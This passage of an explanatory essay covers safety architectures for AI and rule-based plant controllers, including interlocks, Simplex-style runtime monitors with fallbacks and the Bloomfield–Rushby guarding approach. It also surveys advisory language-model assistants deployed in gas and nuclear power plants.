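1. A separate sensor measures the temperature.
2. At 170 °C, a relay cuts the power to a second feed valve, and a spring shuts that valve within two seconds.
3. The program has no connection to the relay, so it cannot hold the valve open.
4. An operator has to find the cause before restarting the plant.

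The safety claim rests on the sensor, the relay and the second valve. Engineers can test all three, and none of them depends on anyone's knowledge of gas or couplings. The drawback is that the plant stops completely every time.

A runtime monitor with a fallback controller can keep the plant running. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that they first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, and *GURU* (2026) reports later uses in flight control and spacecraft. It has three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. On the reactor, the program is the high-performance controller:

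1. Every second, the program proposes a feed rate.
2. The monitor calculates how hot the reactor could get before the fallback controller could take effect.
3. If the result is below 180 °C, the proposed rate goes through to the valve.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over and turns the feed down to a low fixed rate, which a working pump can always handle.
5. Once the temperature is stable again, the monitor can return control to the program.

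In the step 2 calculation, the temperature rises by at most 0.5 °C a second at full feed. One second passes before the next check, the gauge lags by 5 seconds and the valve takes up to 20 seconds to move, which adds up to 26 seconds and 13 °C. With another 2 °C for gauge error, the fallback has to take over at 165 °C. So the monitor contains knowledge of the plant too. If a contractor fits the slower valve motor, which takes 40 seconds, and nobody updates the monitor, the temperature could reach 190 °C.

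Nuclear plants usually combine several such devices. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hierarchy of three systems. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system is guaranteed to start a safe shutdown when a safety limit is broken. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system, although the limitation system almost certainly reduces how often the shutdown system has to act.

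The table compares the reactor designs under invented assumptions. The program chooses a dangerous feed rate ten times a year, and the pump fails once every five years. An operator catches 99 of every 100 dangerous situations. The monitor and fallback deal with 98 of every 100 dangerous feed rates, but they cannot help when the pump fails, because the reactor then overheats even at a low feed rate. The interlock fails once in 4,000 demands.

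| Design | What carries the safety claim | Reactor lost about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | The program's rules | 5 weeks |
| Advice only | The operator | 10 years |
| Program and interlock | The interlock | 400 years |
| Program, monitor and interlock | The interlock, if the monitor keeps demands on it rare | 10,000 years |

The last figure assumes that the monitor and the interlock fail independently, so they need separate temperature sensors. The monitor has to meet only a modest target. Testers can support a claim of 98%, at 99% confidence, with 228 tests without a failure.

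Engineers also have to design the layers together. If the fallback takes over at 165 °C, the temperature may still pass 170 °C and trip the interlock. To prevent that, the fallback has to take over at 155 °C, and the program has to plan for this lower ceiling and give up some production. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about self-driving cars, which may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brakes.

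According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the main attraction of a monitor is that the safety case applies to the monitor and not to the component behind it. Developers could then replace that component without repeating the safety argument, which would suit a rule base that engineers edit every week. But the paper warns that the conditions under which this works had not been stated precisely, and that a widely used certification pattern violates them.

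The reactor shows one way the separation is incomplete. If an edit to the rules doubles the number of dangerous feed rates, the expected time between accidents falls from 10,000 years to about 6,700, even though the monitor and the interlock are unchanged. The owners therefore need to count how often the monitor intervenes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such counts, called safety performance indicators, as early warnings that part of a safety argument is failing. Owners can easily check a limit of ten interventions a year, unlike a limit of one accident in 10,000 years.

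### When a monitor can carry the claim

A monitor can support a safety claim only if it can detect the dangerous state in time, has trustworthy sensors, and has a safe fallback to switch to.

Many diagnoses fail the first condition because nobody can check the answer. Suppose pressure and current drop and the program diagnoses gas. A monitor could check that venting the pump would be safe at the present pressure, but to check that the fault is gas, it would need a better way to tell gas from a sheared coupling. If the owners had one, they would use it instead of the program. The air-load planner was an easier case because a simple program can check a finished plan. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that many schedules, designs and pieces of software can be checked in the same way. They add that a design can be too original for the checking tool. For example, an aerodynamic simulator may be unable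 to handle an aeroplane with different left and right sides.

The owners can still close the feed based on the two low readings alone and use the diagnosis only to decide which repair crew to call.

A monitor can act too late if danger builds up before the quantity it measures changes. Suppose the program runs the reactor at 100 °C, which is too cool for the feed to react, and 200 kg of feed collects in the vessel. Each kilogram can heat the contents by 0.5 °C. When the reaction starts, it may release heat faster than the cooling removes it and take the reactor to 200 °C, even if both valves shut immediately. A monitor that checks only temperature would have let the feed collect, because 100 °C is far below its limit. A better monitor would estimate the unreacted feed and stop the supply before it reached 160 kg. But that estimate requires a theory of the reaction, which makes the monitor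 more complex and harder to validate.

The sensor condition failed in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again and later as a bicycle, so it never established where she was going. A monitor that relied on the same software would have had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guards use no AI to perceive the world or act on it. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect that it has left, and conventional guidance can steer it back. The reactor's monitor also qualifies, provided it uses its own gauge and not the program's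 conclusions.

The last condition is often hard to meet in aviation, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The usual fallback is a pilot. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out that the existing approach relies on the automation handing authority to a human. That becomes a problem when the automation is meant to replace one of the two pilots.

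Human fallbacks also make mistakes. In the 1989 Kegworth crash, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 and smoke filled the cabin. Several instruments correctly showed which engine was faulty, but the pilots shut down the right one because it supplied the cabin air on the earlier models they knew. The left engine then failed and 47 people died.

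### Assuring the surroundings or the component

In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the "dependability perspective". It bases assurance on parts of the system that people understand almost completely, and gives little or no credit to the AI components. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness perspective", where the aim is to assure the AI component itself through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. For a rule base, the equivalents would be reviews, anomaly checks, proofs and tests of the rules. They regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and think many systems need both.

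They doubt expert systems as well as neural networks. They think expert systems died out partly because their rules risked being inconsistent or incomplete, and that modern symbolic AI has much the same problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that architecture, testing and verification cannot guarantee that a system with learned controllers will encounter only the behaviour people anticipated before deployment. It recommends runtime enforcement to complement them.

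Simple guards can prevent only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million car accidents into 37 categories, and automatic braking for an obstacle ahead prevents accidents in only some of them. A guard that could recognise the rest would probably need AI. They argue that such a guard is useful as a middle layer, because it reduces demands on the crude but assured guard behind it. Designers can also make the task easier, for example by running a shuttle bus on a separate track, where it does not need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

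Defenders of the trustworthiness view can argue that a guard prevents only the disasters somebody has defined, while an expert system is valuable for giving right answers. A guard that checks doses will allow a recommendation for the wrong antibiotic if the dose is permitted. Bloomfield and Rushby object that work on trustworthy components often lacks a realistic assessment of the possible harms, or of the confidence needed that they will not occur. They add that methods for guaranteeing a neural network's robustness have so far worked only on relatively simple systems.

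That last point applies less to a rule base, which can earn more credit than a neural network because engineers can read it and prove some of its properties. But they can prove only properties that they can state exactly, and a monitor could often check those same properties in operation. The trustworthiness view helps least with diagnoses that nobody can check, which is where it is needed most. If an unchecked diagnosis could kill someone and the owners cannot remove the dependence on it, Harper's third step seems right.

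### Advisers in power plants

In most of the recent power plant deployments, the system can only give advice. The best documented is an assistant at two gas power plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026), written for the assistant's developer, GE Vernova, describes how it is used. When a turbine shuts itself down, engineers can spend hours tracing which conditions in the control logic could have caused it. The assistant stores that logic as a knowledge graph, with 221,406 nodes at one plant, and answers questions about it in ordinary language.

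The team twice followed something like Harper's first step. In their first prototype, an AI model read the logic from a 6,979-page printout, and only about half of the connections it reported were correct. The team then learned that the engineering software could export the same logic as a table, which they could load in seconds. In the second prototype, a language model planned each search of the graph. The team found that eight fixed types of search covered everything the assistant had to do, so they wrote ordinary code for them. The language model now only helps classify some questions and explains the results.

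They compared the two ways of searching on 40 questions, each asked three times:

| | Language model plans the search | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for correctness | 85% | 94% |
| Median time to answer | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Overlap between repeated searches (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The comparison favours the simpler design, but the 94% figure does not measure accuracy in the field. The test questions came from templates and concerned the logic around one alarm. Software generated the reference answers, and a language model did the grading.

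The fixed searches also do not guarantee that an answer is worded correctly. In the one full answer that Fu and Gabriel print, the language model describes the signal L14HT as a "high-temperature condition" and lists TNK14HS2_SEL among tank indicators. Both descriptions are probably wrong, because engineers conventionally use the number 14 for speed devices and the model itself interprets L14HS as high speed. An engineer could still find the right signals in the graph, which the interface displays unaltered.

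The assistant can read the plant's alarms and past measurements, but it cannot write to the control system. It declines questions outside its eight types and asks the user to choose when a name is ambiguous (one block name occurs in more than 150 places). Engineers rebuild the graph after every change to the control logic, which should prevent errors like the one with the feed valve's new motor. In a replay of an October 2025 shutdown, the assistant found the relevant logic, and a separate tool confirmed from past measurements that a valve had not moved when commanded. Fu and Gabriel did not measure whether the assistant makes operators faster or plants more reliable.

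Nuclear plants have adopted assistants that search documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. One of these tools is NIVA, which Atomic Canyon developed with three industry organisations and launched in August after a six-month pilot. Atomic Canyon (2026) says that NIVA's answers cite the source records. The company also planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later that year, which would bring the system closer to diagnosis.

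World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the assistant's functions and early users but gives no error rate. In *AI at work*, Burkett (2025) reports thousands of documented uses of assistants that employees built at Southern Nuclear, another operator. This shows that people find the assistants convenient, but it doesn't measure how often the answers are right. Atomic Canyon itself considers existing AI benchmarks insufficient for nuclear work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*.

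California's Diablo Canyon plant has used Neutron, another Atomic Canyon tool, regularly since August 2025. KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026) quotes a consultant to the committee, who said that a human makes the decisions and checks that the tool's information is correct. He saw no significant safety concerns but advised the committee to review the plans frequently.

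Some researchers have gone further and let a language model recommend actions. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that received 31 live measurements from a test rig. It attributed a reading of zero power to fully inserted control rods rather than a broken instrument, and recommended moving the rods in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses. The paper concludes that such assistants can improve operators' decisions, but this example shows only that the assistant can produce a plausible answer. To test the conclusion, operators would have to handle the same faults with and without the assistant.

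Advisers that cannot control anything can still affect the interlocks that protect the plant. Suppose a technician at the pump's plant asks an assistant for the interlock's temperature setting, and the assistant retrieves 190 °C from the manual for a similar reactor. If she enters that figure, the interlock will act too late to save the reactor. Technicians should take interlock settings directly from the plant's approved documents, and a second person should test the interlock after every change.
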